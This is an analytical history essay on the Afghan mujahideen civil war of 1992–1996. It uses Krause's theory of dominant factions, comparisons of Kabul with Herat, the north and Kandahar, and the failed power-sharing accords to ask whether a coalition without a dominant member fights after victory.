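# The Afghan mujahideen civil war of 1992–1996 and the problem of victory without a dominant faction

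## The war against the Soviet-backed government and the parties that won it

The Afghan civil war of 1992–1996 was fought among the mujahideen, the winners of the previous war. These resistance parties and commanders had fought Afghanistan's communist government since 1978 and the Soviet army through the 1980s. In April 1992 they took the capital, Kabul, and they were fighting each other in its streets before their new government arrived. The struggle for the city ended only when the Taliban, a newer movement, captured it in September 1996.

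The fall of the old government did very little damage to Kabul. Jeremy Bowen, who reported from the city for the BBC in 1992, remembered it as "very much intact" and said the destruction came afterwards. Human Rights Watch's *Historical Background* (2005) opens with his recollection and confirms that the city was still generally whole after a few days of street fighting in late April. Residents then fled the victors. By August, more than 500,000 people had left the city, according to United Nations figures cited by the political scientist Barnett Rubin in *Post-Cold War State Disintegration* (1993).

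The Afghan case suggests that when a coalition overthrows a government and no member is strong enough to dominate the rest, the members will fight a long and destructive war with one another. Afghanistan fits this claim well, but a single case can't establish a general rule. Judging the claim requires knowing whether the lack of a dominant member caused the war or merely accompanied other causes, and how other victorious coalitions have fared.

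### Coup, invasion and revolt

Afghanistan was a monarchy until 1973, when Muhammad Daoud Khan deposed his cousin, King Zahir Shah, and made himself president. On 27 April 1978 officers from the People's Democratic Party of Afghanistan (PDPA), a small Marxist-Leninist party, killed Daoud and took power in a coup. The PDPA consisted of two rival factions. Khalq ("the masses") recruited newly educated men from the countryside, mostly Pashtuns, the largest ethnic group and the one the country's kings had come from. Parcham ("the flag") drew on the urban elite and had many more Persian speakers. The factions had split in 1967 and reunited only in 1977, under Soviet pressure. Their feud never ended, and in 1992 it helped decide which rebels got into Kabul.

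Khalq became the dominant faction in 1978. Its leaders pushed Parcham out of the government within months and set about remaking rural society by decree and terror. Human Rights Watch's *Historical Background*, written in 1991 while the communists still held Kabul, reports some 12,000 executions in a single prison, a figure that later Afghan governments acknowledged. Revolts broke out across the country. The exiled parties that later claimed to lead the resistance had not started it. Rubin notes that most of the revolts had no link to any national political group.

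By late 1979 mutiny and desertion were dissolving the Afghan army. The Soviet Union began flying in troops on 24 December, killed the Khalq leader Hafizullah Amin three days later and put Babrak Karmal of Parcham in his place. The Soviet force soon passed 100,000 men. The war that followed killed more than a million Afghans, out of a population of about 15.5 million, and drove over five million abroad.

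### The parties

Most foreign aid to the resistance came from the United States and Saudi Arabia and passed through Pakistan, whose military intelligence service, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), decided who got it. In 1981 Pakistan recognised seven Sunni parties based in Peshawar, near the Afghan border, and required every refugee and commander to join one of them to receive help, so commanders signed up to get weapons, and some changed party to get better ones. Human Rights Watch wrote in 1991 that the fighters accepted the Peshawar leaders as go-betweens with the donors but never saw them as the country's future rulers. The Shia groups, whose support came largely from the Hazara minority, looked to Iran and were outside the Peshawar system.

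Five organisations matter most for what happened in and after April 1992.

| Party | Leader | Main following | Foreign patron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamiat-e Islami (Jamiat) | Burhanuddin Rabbani; chief commander Ahmad Shah Massoud, whose own network was Shura-e Nazar | Tajiks, the Persian speakers of the northeast | A share of the aid sent through Pakistan, smaller than Hezb-e Islami's |
| Hezb-e Islami | Gulbuddin Hekmatyar | Pashtuns, many with a secular education and weak tribal ties | Pakistan's ISI, with American and Saudi money |
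| Ittihad-e Islami (Ittihad) | Abdul Rasul Sayyaf | Pashtuns, with a stronghold at Paghman, west of Kabul | Saudi Arabia |
| Hezb-e Wahdat (Wahdat) | Abdul Ali Mazari | Shia Hazaras | Iran |
| Junbish-e Milli (Junbish) | Abdul Rashid Dostum | Uzbek and Turkmen militiamen of the north | The Soviet Union, through the Kabul government, until 1992 |

Jamiat and Hezb-e Islami had once been a single party, which grew out of an Islamist circle at Kabul University, where Rabbani taught Islamic law. Daoud's police drove its leaders to Peshawar in 1973–74, and Hekmatyar broke away there in 1976–77 to lead a more radical group, so the two parties' quarrel was older than the war. By the end of the 1980s Jamiat had the largest following of any party, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mujahidin Parties*, while Hekmatyar had received the largest share of the CIA's covert military aid. Wahdat and Junbish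 formed later. Mazari built Wahdat by uniting eight Shia parties, according to Human Rights Watch's later profiles of the factions, and Junbish brought together militias that had fought for the communist government until early 1992.

The other Peshawar parties were weaker. Yunus Khalis led a smaller Hezb-e Islami, which had split from Hekmatyar's and had a tribal base around Jalalabad. Mohammad Nabi Mohammadi headed Harakat-e Inqilab-e Islami, a party of traditional clergy, and Sayed Ahmed Gailani led a royalist front with ties to the old elite. Sibghatullah Mujaddidi, a cleric from a prominent Sufi family, had the smallest party and later became the first president of the victors' government. A separate Shia party, Mohammad Asef Mohseni's Harakat-e Islami, also took Iranian support but never joined Wahdat.

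### Were they even a coalition?

A common-enemy coalition is an alliance whose members agree on whom to remove but not on what should follow. Scholars of revolution call it a negative coalition. Mark Beissinger, a political scientist at Princeton, used the term for the crowds of Ukraine's Orange Revolution in 2004, after surveys showed that most participants were only weakly committed to the revolution's democratic programme. Good Authority's *Why we should be sober about the long-term prospects of stable democracy* describes what people in such movements share as "common disdain for the incumbent regime". Beissinger was contrasting quick urban uprisings with long peasant revolutions, so the term applies only loosely to a fourteen-year guerrilla war.

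The CIA's *The Afghan Resistance* (1984), a secret assessment since released in part, names only two things the groups had in common: Islam, and the wish to drive out the Soviets and replace the government in Kabul. Even Islam gave them no shared programme, because they disagreed about what defending it meant.

The same assessment contains evidence that many of them fell short of even the minimal standard of fighting the common enemy. Sayyid Muhammad Hassan Jaglan, a commander in the Hazara highlands, had 15,000 to 20,000 men, more than twice Massoud's strength by the CIA's estimates. Yet he was so busy with rival resistance groups in 1983 that he had neither the time nor the men to start operations against the Soviets. Jaglan did have an agreement with Jamiat's forces in neighbouring Ghor province, but it was directed against other mujahideen. He stopped Hezb-e Islami's convoys from crossing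 his territory, and in exchange Jamiat stopped Iranian weapons from reaching one of his Hazara rivals. The CIA's analysts thought Jaglan far more typical than Massoud, who was trying to build ties across party lines, though even Massoud had made a ceasefire with the Soviets early that year.

Money from outside could not hold the parties together either. In spring 1983 backers in the Gulf states and Pakistan offered as much as $40 million if the Islamist parties would disband and merge. The parties announced a merger in May but kept operating separately. In October Hekmatyar's men attacked those of Sayyaf, who headed the new alliance, and in December Khalis accused Sayyaf of misusing the funds and walked out. Two years later all seven Peshawar parties formed a union whose leaders took six-month turns as spokesman. According to *Disinterest in Unity*, part of the Library of Congress' country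 study of Afghanistan, very little else changed: the parties kept their own commanders and foreign contacts, and their units still charged each other road tolls, seized each other's supplies and often fought. In February 1988 the Los Angeles Times (1988) wrote that reports of battles among the main rebel groups were nearly as common as reports of battles with Soviet and government troops. The number of reports is a poor measure of the scale of fighting, since a skirmish over a supply convoy and a Soviet offensive each count as one, but it does show that infighting was routine while the Soviet army was still in the country.

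### The enemy leaves, and the government survives

The Soviet Union withdrew its last troops by 15 February 1989 under the Geneva Accords of April 1988. It left behind a government under Najibullah, a former chief of the secret police who had replaced Karmal in 1986. American officials expected the government to collapse within six to twelve months, but it lasted more than three years.

Soviet aid was one reason the Kabul government survived the withdrawal of Soviet troops. Human Rights Watch gives estimates of $36–48 billion in military aid from Moscow to Kabul over the 1980s, compared with $6–12 billion for the mujahideen, and Soviet supplies continued after the troops left. The other reason was that the opposition was divided. In February 1989 the United States, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia pressed the Peshawar parties into choosing a government in exile, headed by Mujaddidi. The Shia parties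 took no part, and the commanders inside Afghanistan rejected the result. In March the ISI sent the mujahideen to attack the eastern city of Jalalabad, to give this government a seat on Afghan soil. Many local commanders thought the attack premature. Rival groups failed to coordinate and withheld help from one another, and the garrison, which feared a massacre if it surrendered, fought them off.

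In July 1989 Hekmatyar's forces ambushed a party of Massoud's men in the northern province of Takhar. Around thirty died. Accounts of how many were senior commanders range from seven, in the Library of Congress' *Internecine Violence*, to more than a dozen, in Human Rights Watch's 1991 history. Massoud lost officers he needed for an offensive planned for late summer. He captured the men responsible, and an Islamic court at his headquarters had them executed. In August Ittihad and Mohammadi's Harakat fought for several weeks over a bridge in Helmand province where armed groups collected tolls, according to *Harakat-i Inqilab-i Islami-yi Afghanistan*, an entry in Uppsala University's conflict database (UCDP).

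The Uppsala researchers connect this violence with the Soviet departure, arguing that the mujahideen lost their unity once their common enemy left. For many fighters, as Rubin observes, the withdrawal meant the end of the jihad, and what remained was a contest for power among Afghans. But it is hard to say how much worse the infighting became, because the Uppsala record of the conflict between Jamiat and Hezb-e Islami begins only in 1989. Evidence from 1983 and 1988 also suggests that the Soviet presence had, at best, only loosely restrained the infighting.

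In March 1990, Hekmatyar allied himself with part of the government he was fighting. Najibullah's defence minister, General Shahnawaz Tanai, a hardline communist from the Khalq faction, launched a coup on 6 March. Hekmatyar declared his support at a press conference in Islamabad the same day, and UCDP's *Military faction (forces of Shahnawaz Tanay)* reports that he also helped plan it. According to the Library of Congress, his troops were to attack Kabul at the same time, but faulty communications spoiled the plan. Najibullah crushed the revolt and Tanai escaped to Pakistan. Tanai later told IWPR, a news organisation that reports from conflict zones, that neither Pakistan nor any mujahideen party had known of the coup beforehand. That is difficult to believe, because Hekmatyar backed the revolt within hours and the ISI was soon pressing the other parties to do the same.

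They refused. Sayyaf, who had sided with Hekmatyar in the past, said of Tanai, "He is no different than Najib" (Los Angeles Times 1990). Rabbani also saw no visible difference between the two communists, according to an account in Dawn (2005). Many Afghans blamed Tanai for the 1979 bombing of Herat, which had killed thousands. Hekmatyar evidently preferred sharing a government with Khalq officers to waiting for a victory he would have to share with Jamiat.

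The mujahideen were a common-enemy coalition in a thin sense. They agreed on removing Najibullah, and no significant resistance leader accepted his repeated offers to share power. Massoud turned down the defence ministry. But they did not agree that removing him came before weakening one another, and Hekmatyar, at least, was ready to make exceptions for some communists. Victory did not create their rivalry, since the parties that met in Kabul in 1992 had been killing each other for most of a decade. This matters for the general claim, because a coalition with equally balanced members and a less violent history might behave differently, and the Afghan case alone cannot settle whether it would.

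### The fall of Kabul

Najibullah finally fell because the Soviet Union, which backed him, and the United States, which backed his enemies, agreed on 13 September 1991 to end all arms supplies to their Afghan clients from 1 January 1992. Pakistan and Saudi Arabia indicated that they would go along. The United Nations had already proposed a peace plan, with a ceasefire, a transitional authority and then elections, but it had no troops to enforce the plan. No one provided for disarming the various Afghan forces or merging them into one. The planners assumed that once foreign supplies stopped, every faction would have to turn to an internationally sponsored interim government for money.

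Rubin explains that this reasoning failed because the plan was designed for a stalemate, in which each side negotiates because neither can win. Cutting off the arms broke the stalemate, since Kabul depended on Soviet aid far more than the rural commanders depended on anyone. In January 1992, non-Pashtun generals in the north rebelled because they feared that Najibullah was about to replace them with Pashtuns. Dostum, whose Uzbek militia was the government's most powerful unit, took over the revolt and allied himself with Massoud and with Wahdat's commanders.

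Benon Sevan, the UN envoy, was meanwhile working to get Najibullah to promise publicly that he would go. Washington and Islamabad wanted the promise so that they could press the reluctant Islamist parties into the talks. Najibullah gave it on television on 18 March, agreeing to hand over "all powers and executive authority" once an interim government was ready. The effect was the opposite of the one intended. Officials and officers who had been hedging now had every reason to find a new protector at once. The next day Dostum and his allies took Mazar-e Sharif, the main city of the north, and with it control of the government's forces from the Soviet border almost to Kabul. (Human Rights Watch dates Dostum's defection to that day; Rubin has him in open revolt since January.)

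On 2 April Sevan said, "We believe peace is at hand" (Los Angeles Times, *Afghan Leader, Rebels Endorse Plan to End War*). On 10 April the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, announced a faster plan, in which a council of fifteen "impartial personalities" would take over from Najibullah, govern for about 45 days and then give way to an interim government. The main leaders on all sides accepted under heavy American and Pakistani pressure. A UN aircraft was to bring the council to Kabul on the night of 15 April and carry Najibullah out, while the mujahideen stayed outside the city.

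By then Massoud and Dostum had troops just north of Kabul and held the air base at Bagram. During the day Rabbani, whose party seemed about to win the capital outright, began to waver. Another mujahideen official proposed that the parties form a government themselves instead. The UN asked for a list of its members, but the leaders could not agree on one, and Sevan flew in without a council. Meanwhile, Dostum's and Massoud's allies had flown between 750 and 1,000 soldiers from the north to seize the airport, and militiamen turned Najibullah's car back on its way there. He took refuge in the UN compound, where he stayed until the Taliban killed him four years later. A former member of the PDPA's Central Committee told Rubin that the whole plan had been "a joke", because the council's members "did not command any military forces". This is a fair summary of the flaw, since the council could have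 received power from Najibullah only while he still held it.

For more than a week nobody governed Kabul. The Parcham officers who had turned on Najibullah secretly invited Massoud to come in as head of state. Massoud declined and urged the leaders in Peshawar to form a government quickly, but they argued for ten days. *Acting President Calls for Peaceful Transfer*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that when the acting president, Abdul Rahim Hatif, was asked how soon the mujahideen could form a government, he replied, "It's best to ask them." Meanwhile, the government's army broke up, largely along ethnic lines. Pashtun officers, mostly from Khalq, turned to Hekmatyar, who had courted them at least since the Tanai affair. Tajik officers went to Massoud, and Uzbeks to Dostum.

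Hekmatyar used the delay to slip unarmed fighters into Kabul, where they collected weapons from sympathisers in the interior ministry. His regular troops meanwhile crossed from Pakistan and took up positions south of the city. Massoud and Dostum sent in their own forces to forestall him. Human Rights Watch dates their entry to 24 April, the Library of Congress' *The Peshawar Accord, April 25, 1992* dates the decision to send them to 25 April, and Rubin has them entering on 26 April, though they already held the airport. Government troops put up no resistance, so the first battle for Kabul was between mujahideen. Jamiat's men attacked Hezb-e Islami at the interior ministry and the presidential palace, and shelling and street fighting continued through 25 and 26 April. On 26 April the leaders in Peshawar finally announced a power-sharing agreement, the Peshawar Accord.

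By 27 April Massoud and Dostum had driven Hezb-e Islami out of Kabul. Ittihad, Wahdat and Mohseni's Harakat then entered the city, each with its own fighters. Hekmatyar's main force had retreated only as far as the southern outskirts, and Kabul was still within range of his artillery.

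## What a dominant faction is, and why none existed in April 1992

Massoud and Dostum drove Hezb-e Islami out of Kabul together. In *Kabul at War (1992-1996)*, the political scientist Gilles Dorronsoro (2007) judges that no party could have held the city alone, so anyone who wanted to govern there needed partners. But saying that none of the victors was dominant requires a measure of dominance that doesn't depend on how the war turned out. If a party counts as dominant only when nobody dares to fight it, then every civil war lacks a dominant party by definition, and pointing to that lack doesn't explain why the war happened.

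### How much stronger than the rest

Peter Krause's *The Structure of Success* (2013) studies movements trying to win a new state. It calls a group within a movement "significant" if it is the strongest, or if it has at least a third of the strongest group's members, wealth or seats in shared political bodies. When a movement has only one significant group, that group is its hegemon, or dominant faction. Krause's later book, *Rebel Power* (2017), keeps the one-third threshold but counts popular support instead of seats.

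Krause counts a group as a serious rival if it has at least a third of the leading group's strength. Scholars of international relations usually require at least half before they call a state a great power. Krause uses a lower figure because armed groups grow and shrink much faster than states, and a group with a third of its rival's recruits or money can realistically overtake it.

Dominance on this measure has little to do with the number of groups. A party with 30,000 men does not dominate a single rival with 12,000, but it does dominate ten rivals with 4,000 each, even though together they outnumber it. Krause argues that adding ten groups of ten people to a movement probably changes nothing, while adding one group of 10,000 changes a great deal. Kristin Bakke, reviewing the book in *Roundtable 10-16* (McAllister, Bakke and colleagues, 2018), thinks this goes too far, because other studies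 have found that the number of groups helps to predict infighting and changes of side. That seems right, but it makes the number of groups a second cause to consider rather than a measure of dominance.

Krause defines a group by a leadership with authority over its members, and few Afghan parties met that standard everywhere they operated. Giustozzi (2006) reports in *Genesis of a 'Prince'* that Ismail Khan, who led Jamiat's forces around the western city of Herat, never accepted directives from the party's leadership. Jamiat could therefore be nominally the largest party but unable to bring most of its forces to Kabul.

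An alliance is not a dominant faction either, because its members remain loyal to their own groups. Christia (2012), in *The Afghan Intra-Mujahedin War, 1992–1998*, found that the leaders of these groups in Afghanistan kept changing partners as the balance of power shifted.

Krause tested whether dominance matters by examining seventeen campaigns by the Palestinian and Algerian national movements. In eight of the ten Palestinian periods, several significant groups competed without a common alliance, and all eight ended in failure. In 1974 the main groups briefly united, and the movement won recognition at the United Nations. The greatest success came in 1986–96, when Fatah was dominant and could control the first intifada, the uprising that began in 1987, limit the violence and sign the Oslo accords with Israel.

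The explanation is that each group wants to survive and gain power for itself. A dominant group has little to fear from its allies, so its main enemy is the government, and victory will put it in office. A group that leads by a small margin has to watch its rivals, who may even prefer to delay a victory that would install someone else. The leading group could promise them a share of power, but once it controls a state it will be much stronger and can break the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it.

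The ten periods all come from one movement, so they are not independent tests, and only one of them had a dominant group. Adria Lawrence, another reviewer in the roundtable, doubts that a consistently dominant group would have won the Palestinians a state. She argues that Krause pays too little attention to the strength of the Palestinians' opponent. The Afghan case supports her criticism. The mujahideen won without a dominant group, largely because Moscow stopped supplying their opponent.

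A more serious difficulty with using Krause's findings to explain the war of 1992 is that they concern which movements win. Bakke points out that the connection between a movement's wartime structure and stability afterwards still needs systematic study. Krause's own expectations are almost the reverse of the general claim that victory without a dominant group leads to war. Manara Magazine's *The Dilemma for Rebel Leaders* (2020), a short statement of the theory, describes movements with several strong organisations as "primed for power-sharing and pluralism" if they win at all. Dominant groups, by contrast, tend to keep power for themselves, as the National Liberation Front did in Algeria and the Eritrean People's Liberation Front in Eritrea. Similar strength alone therefore doesn't determine whether rivals share power or fight over it. Krause provides a good definition of dominance, but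 no evidence that its absence leads the victors to fight each other.

### The balance of forces in Kabul

The comparison below describes the situation in spring and summer 1992 and draws on Rubin, Human Rights Watch, Dorronsoro, Giustozzi and UCDP's *Junbish-i Milli-yi Islami*.

| Party | Fighters | Heavy weapons | Territory | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamiat | The largest mujahideen force, under Massoud; no firm total | Bagram air base; the government's air force | The northeast, parts of Kabul and, nominally, Herat | A share of the aid sent through Pakistan |
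| Hezb-e Islami | A conventional army recruited in refugee camps; no firm total | Rockets, artillery and tanks | The southern edge of Kabul; no large city | Most American and Saudi aid in the 1980s; the ISI |
| Junbish | Over 40,000 | The arms depot at Hairatan, on the Soviet border | Mazar-e Sharif and much of the north; positions in Kabul | Turkey, allegedly $10 million in 1992, shared with a smaller ally |
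| Wahdat | No firm total | Unclear | The central highlands and western Kabul | Iran |
| Ittihad | No firm total | Rockets | Paghman and the hills west of Kabul | Saudi Arabia |

These figures are poor. Only Junbish has a usable total for the whole party, and even that is doubtful, because Najibullah's government suspected the northern militias of drawing pay for soldiers who didn't exist. UCDP puts Junbish at about 65,000 troops in 1993–95, while the party itself said it could raise 120,000 to 150,000 in a crisis. For the other parties we have mostly rankings. Rubin calls Massoud's force the largest among the mujahideen, and Dostum's had been the strongest in Najibullah's army, but these rankings don't show how the two forces compared with each other.

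The sources also disagree about Hekmatyar's funding. Rubin reports that Washington secretly decided in autumn 1989 to stop giving Hezb-e Islami weapons bought with American funds. Saudi Arabia made up the difference, but suspended its payments, at least for a time, after Hekmatyar's party opposed the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991. Human Rights Watch reports that the CIA was still sending most American aid through Hekmatyar in 1991, including Soviet-made tanks captured in Iraq. On either account, Hezb-e Islami reached Kabul with a well-equipped army, and Rubin adds that the ISI kept helping it recruit men and move weapons from Pakistan in 1992.

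The numbers are rough but good enough for Krause's test. If Junbish had 40,000 men, Jamiat would have needed more than 120,000 to dominate it. Ismail Khan had at most 15,000 followers, most of them only loosely attached to him, and the CIA had put Massoud's force at fewer than 10,000 in 1984. Massoud's force had grown a great deal since then, but hardly enough to bring Jamiat to 120,000. Even if half of Dostum's soldiers existed only on the payroll, Jamiat would still have needed more than 60,000.

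Junbish would have been the dominant party only if every rival had fewer than about 13,000 men. Massoud's force was presumably larger than that, since Rubin ranks it above all other mujahideen forces, including Ismail Khan's. Hezb-e Islami qualifies as a significant group on funding alone, so Kabul had at least three significant groups. It isn't clear whether Wahdat and Ittihad also reached the threshold, but this makes little difference, because Krause's important distinction is between one significant group and two or more.

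Krause leaves weapons out of the measure because many groups in national movements are unarmed. As a result, the measure probably underrates the weaker parties in Kabul. Hekmatyar had lost the city and held no other city, but he could still fire rockets into it. Stopping a rival from governing takes much less strength than governing. A party with well under a third of Massoud's men could have done the same, so a force that wanted to rule Kabul in peace may have needed a larger lead than Krause's definition requires.

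### Was Massoud already dominant?

Massoud looked like the winner on paper. Jamiat's and Junbish's troops had occupied most of the ministries in April, he was defence minister, and Rabbani became president that summer. If that made Jamiat dominant, the Afghan war was a revolt against a dominant faction and counts against the general claim.

According to Dorronsoro, heading a ministry in April 1992 meant little more than controlling its building. Customs duties had been the state's main source of income, and Rubin notes that regional councils now held all the major customs posts and kept the money. The ministries did allow Jamiat to represent Afghanistan abroad and to print banknotes, which it occasionally used to pay officials in the provinces. But its rivals contested the currency. Dostum had his own notes printed in Uzbekistan, and Hezb-e Islami refused to accept the 5,000-afghani note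 that Rabbani's government issued in October 1994.

Massoud's quick success in April is a better argument for his dominance. When a ceasefire stopped the fighting in August 1992, he would have preferred to destroy Hekmatyar's forces from the air. Dorronsoro thinks Massoud's plan to rebuild the state around himself might eventually have worked if the Taliban had not appeared.

But Massoud had taken Kabul with Dostum's help, and Hekmatyar remained on the city's southern edge for almost three more years, until the Taliban drove him out in February 1995. His defeat isolated his ally Wahdat, and only then did Massoud gain control of the whole city. In Krause's terms, Massoud was a leader, the strongest of several serious competitors. He was on the way to becoming a hegemon in 1995, but by then he faced a new and stronger enemy in the Taliban.

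### An army with several heirs

The quickest way for any party to become dominant in April 1992 was to inherit Najibullah's army. A party that won over all the army's officers would have had its tanks, aircraft and artillery, and the garrison of Kabul. The Parcham officers who offered to make Massoud head of state came closest to arranging this, but they could deliver only the units that obeyed them, and their Khalq rivals were already arming Hekmatyar's men.

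The split between Pashtun, Tajik and Uzbek officers continued after the battle for the city. Human Rights Watch reports that thousands of soldiers and policemen joined one of the party militias or the forces Massoud led for the new government, while others deserted. Some Pashtun officials who had backed Hezb-e Islami left Kabul with it, and others moved to Ittihad, the other mainly Pashtun party in the area. According to Rubin, Parcham officers and the Iranian embassy armed Shia fighters inside Kabul. In the provinces, garrisons surrendered to local councils, some of which included commanders from both sides of the old war.

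Najibullah had done much to bring this about. He had given local authorities more and more autonomy, paid militias to fight the mujahideen, and built up Dostum's Uzbek force partly as a counterweight to his enemies in Khalq. These measures helped keep him in power after the Soviet withdrawal, but they left an army of separate parts that distrusted one another. According to UCDP, the northern revolt began when the government threatened to cut the number of militia salaries and then ordered General Mumin, who had been passing extra supplies to the militias, to give up command of the garrison at Hairatan. Mumin commanded the north's main weapons store and took it with him to Dostum's side.

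Foreign governments had done much the same on the other side of the war. *Afghanistan: The Forgotten Crisis*, a background paper on the country's refugees, says the superpowers and their regional successors lavished modern weapons on almost every social group and would-be leader. A party that lost its share of Najibullah's army could still fight with the weapons its patrons had given it.

The lack of a dominant faction seems to have been more than a symptom of ethnic division, which only partly explains the war. Ethnicity shaped the defections, but so did older ties, such as Hekmatyar's with the Khalq officers. An officer who expected the state to collapse within days would go to whichever leader seemed likeliest to protect him, usually one from his own group. Dorronsoro also rejects the idea that ethnic hatred drove the war and sees the violence as the unintended result of calculated strategies.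 The ethnic split explains well why nobody inherited the whole army, but not why Hezb-e Islami and Ittihad, both mainly Pashtun, stayed apart, or why Tajik, Uzbek and Hazara leaders who had overthrown Najibullah together later fought one another.

### Herat and the north

The government collapsed all over Afghanistan within a few weeks, but the results differed by region. Dorronsoro writes that there was much less fighting in most provinces after April 1992 than before, and that fairly stable territories formed around Herat, Mazar-e Sharif and Jalalabad. Rebuilding began in Herat while Kabul was under rocket fire. If dominance keeps the peace, the calmer places should be those where one force prevailed.

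Herat fits, although troop numbers in 1991 did not suggest it. At his peak Ismail Khan had about 2,000 core fighters and perhaps 13,000 loose followers. The government had at least 40,000 militiamen in the province, many of them former mujahideen it had bought, and in May 1991 it began a ten-month siege of his forces in Zindajan district. Giustozzi suspects that the siege ended in early 1992 more because of political changes in Moscow and secret dealings than because of the fighting, but Ismail Khan presented it as a great victory, and most of the region's commanders accepted him as their leader.

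Herat had a single ruler after April 1992 largely because its communist officials, unlike those in Kabul, handed the city to one man. When Najibullah fell, orders came from the capital to surrender Herat to Juma Gul, a Hezb-e Islami commander who had formally joined the government. The local officials gave it to Ismail Khan instead, and he soon pushed them aside. Giustozzi thinks that without Ismail Khan's contacts among the officials, the militias would have allied with Hezb-e Islami and been much stronger than he was.

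He had also spent a decade removing competitors. From the early 1980s he had a near monopoly on the weapons that Jamiat sent to the region, and he withheld supplies from disobedient commanders. Former insurgents alleged to Giustozzi that Ismail Khan had a part in the deaths of ten Jamiat commanders, though it was impossible to establish who had ordered the killings. Only one of the party's main strongmen in the province at the start of the war survived to the end. Herat's peace after 1992 thus came partly from an earlier struggle among the mujahideen, and a fair comparison with Kabul would have to include that violence.

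Dostum came to dominate the north later than the phrase "Dostum's territory" suggests. *The Ethnicisation of an Afghan Faction* (Giustozzi, 2005) describes Junbish in 1992 as a broad regional coalition in which former communists and mujahideen had roughly equal shares of the executive council. Dostum was its most prominent general but not its obvious leader. His deputies included Ustad Atta, Jamiat's northern commander, who wanted to lead the region himself. Another ally, Azad Beg, hoped to be the political leader of the Turkic peoples and leave military matters to Dostum.

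Dostum had the stocks at Hairatan and could use them to reward anyone who joined him. Atta took Jamiat's northern branch out of Junbish in 1993, but many of its field commanders stayed with Dostum. Most of Azad Beg's commanders also joined Dostum, whose side eliminated the few who resisted. Dostum had already won the contest by the time Azad Beg broke with him in 1994. Yet Mazar-e Sharif had been far calmer than Kabul from the beginning, while the coalition's leadership was still in dispute. Dostum's military lead may have been large enough in 1992 to discourage a challenge. But the northern leaders also had a common interest in keeping Kabul from ruling them, and that may have been enough to keep the peace for a year or so.

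### Dominance or the value of the prize

Kabul differed from these cities because it was the capital, whatever the balance of forces inside it. Whoever held it could claim to be the government of Afghanistan, and all the parties believed that the country's future political order would be decided there. Dorronsoro calls the city a politically "empty" space because no important military or political force came from Kabul itself. Herat and Mazar-e Sharif were each home to such a force. Massoud, Hekmatyar and Sayyaf were all outsiders in Kabul, and each needed it badly because none of them controlled another major city.

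The other two parties, Wahdat and Junbish, hoped instead for regional autonomy, and they expected that Sunni Islamists would control any strong central government and refuse to grant it. Dorronsoro concludes that they kept troops in Kabul mainly to stop anyone from rebuilding such a government. This gave them a reason to oppose whichever coalition was winning. A party close to dominance in Kabul would have alarmed them more than a weak one, so a party that grew stronger there could provoke fighting as well as deter it.

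Kandahar, the largest city of the south, helps to separate the two explanations. Several commanders shared it after 1992, and their men robbed and taxed travellers at roadblocks and sometimes fought one another, but the city did not suffer bombardment on the scale of Kabul's. Division alone apparently brought disorder and small wars, while the long battle with heavy weapons took place in Kabul, where the factions were also fighting for control of the state.

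Giustozzi's *The Missing Ingredient*, a study of the war around Herat, attributes the failure to rebuild a national state after 1992 to the weakness of ideological organisations in the resistance, whose local leaders were mostly strongmen and warlords. This may well explain the divided control of the provinces. It is less convincing for Kabul, where Hezb-e Islami and Jamiat, the two parties with the clearest plans for a centralised Islamic state, were also the bitterest enemies.

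Comparing regions gives some support to the idea that a dominant faction brings peace, mostly because of Herat. It is unclear how much of Herat's calm was due to Ismail Khan's supremacy, because his strongest potential rivals were busy in Kabul and had less to gain in the west. Jalalabad suggests that peace does not require dominance. It was relatively stable, although councils of commanders, rather than one ruler, held power in the Pashtun east. Rubin writes that these commanders cared more about local autonomy and the opium trade than about who governed in Kabul.

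## The power-sharing agreements and why they failed

No party could govern Kabul alone, so the parties tried to share power. They made four agreements between April 1992 and May 1993, and in 1994 the United Nations sent a mission to arrange a fifth. All of them failed, some within days.

| Agreement | Who took part | Enforcement | How it broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peshawar Accord, April 1992 | Party leaders in Peshawar; the text carries no signatures | None | Hezb-e Islami attacked Kabul; Rabbani outstayed his term |
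| Deal of 25 May 1992 | Massoud and Hekmatyar | A truce force set up days earlier | Rockets hit the president's plane on 29 May |
| Islamabad Accord, March 1993 | Eight parties, without Junbish | Monitors only | Disputes over the cabinet and the defence ministry; heavy fighting by May |
| Jalalabad agreement, May 1993 | The leaders of all the parties | Commissions of the parties themselves | Hekmatyar stayed outside Kabul, then attacked it with Dostum in January 1994 |
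| UN plan, 1994–95 | Rabbani and his rivals, in principle | An Afghan security force that nobody formed | Rabbani stayed in office |

### The premiership in the Peshawar Accord

The *Peshawar Accord*, dated 24 April 1992, assigned the post of prime minister to Hekmatyar's party, Hezb-e Islami. It also said that the party heads would choose the prime minister and the other ministers from the "second grade members" of the parties. Read literally, this let Hekmatyar name the prime minister but not take the post himself, although the Library of Congress account says he could have taken it. Human Rights Watch writes that the accord left Hekmatyar "entirely sidelined" from the government, but this is true at most of Hekmatyar himself, not of his party. Abdul Sabur Farid, a Hezb-e Islami commander, became prime minister on 6 July 1992, and Rabbani dismissed him in mid-August because of Hekmatyar's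 rocket attacks on the capital.

The rule about second-rank members suited Jamiat. It did not cover the presidency, which Rabbani was to hold, and it allowed Massoud to run the defence ministry because he was formally Rabbani's subordinate. Jamiat thus had its political leader and its best commander in two of the most powerful posts, while Hekmatyar had to send a deputy. Nothing in the text indicates that Hekmatyar accepted these terms, and his men were fighting Massoud's in Kabul when the leaders in Peshawar announced the agreement.

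Among the other posts, the interior ministry went to Ittihad, education to Khalis's party, foreign affairs to Gailani's royalists and the Supreme Court to Mohammadi's Harakat. The agreement listed Wahdat only among the groups that would get ministries later, and it omitted Junbish, whose soldiers were helping Massoud take Kabul. Mujaddidi was to lead a 51-member body to the city and act as president for two months. Rabbani would then take over for four months, a period that "will not be extended even by a day".

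PA-X's *Peshawar Accord*, an entry in a database of peace agreements, lists no provisions for a ceasefire, the armed forces, security guarantees or enforcement. The leaders had divided up the ministries of a state whose army was breaking apart, but had not settled who would command the pieces.

Mujaddidi handed the presidency to Rabbani at the end of June, as agreed, though Rabbani hardly needed to rely on Mujaddidi's promise. According to Human Rights Watch's *The Battle for Kabul*, Rabbani's and Massoud's forces already controlled most of the capital's ministries and security services.

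### The deal of 25 May

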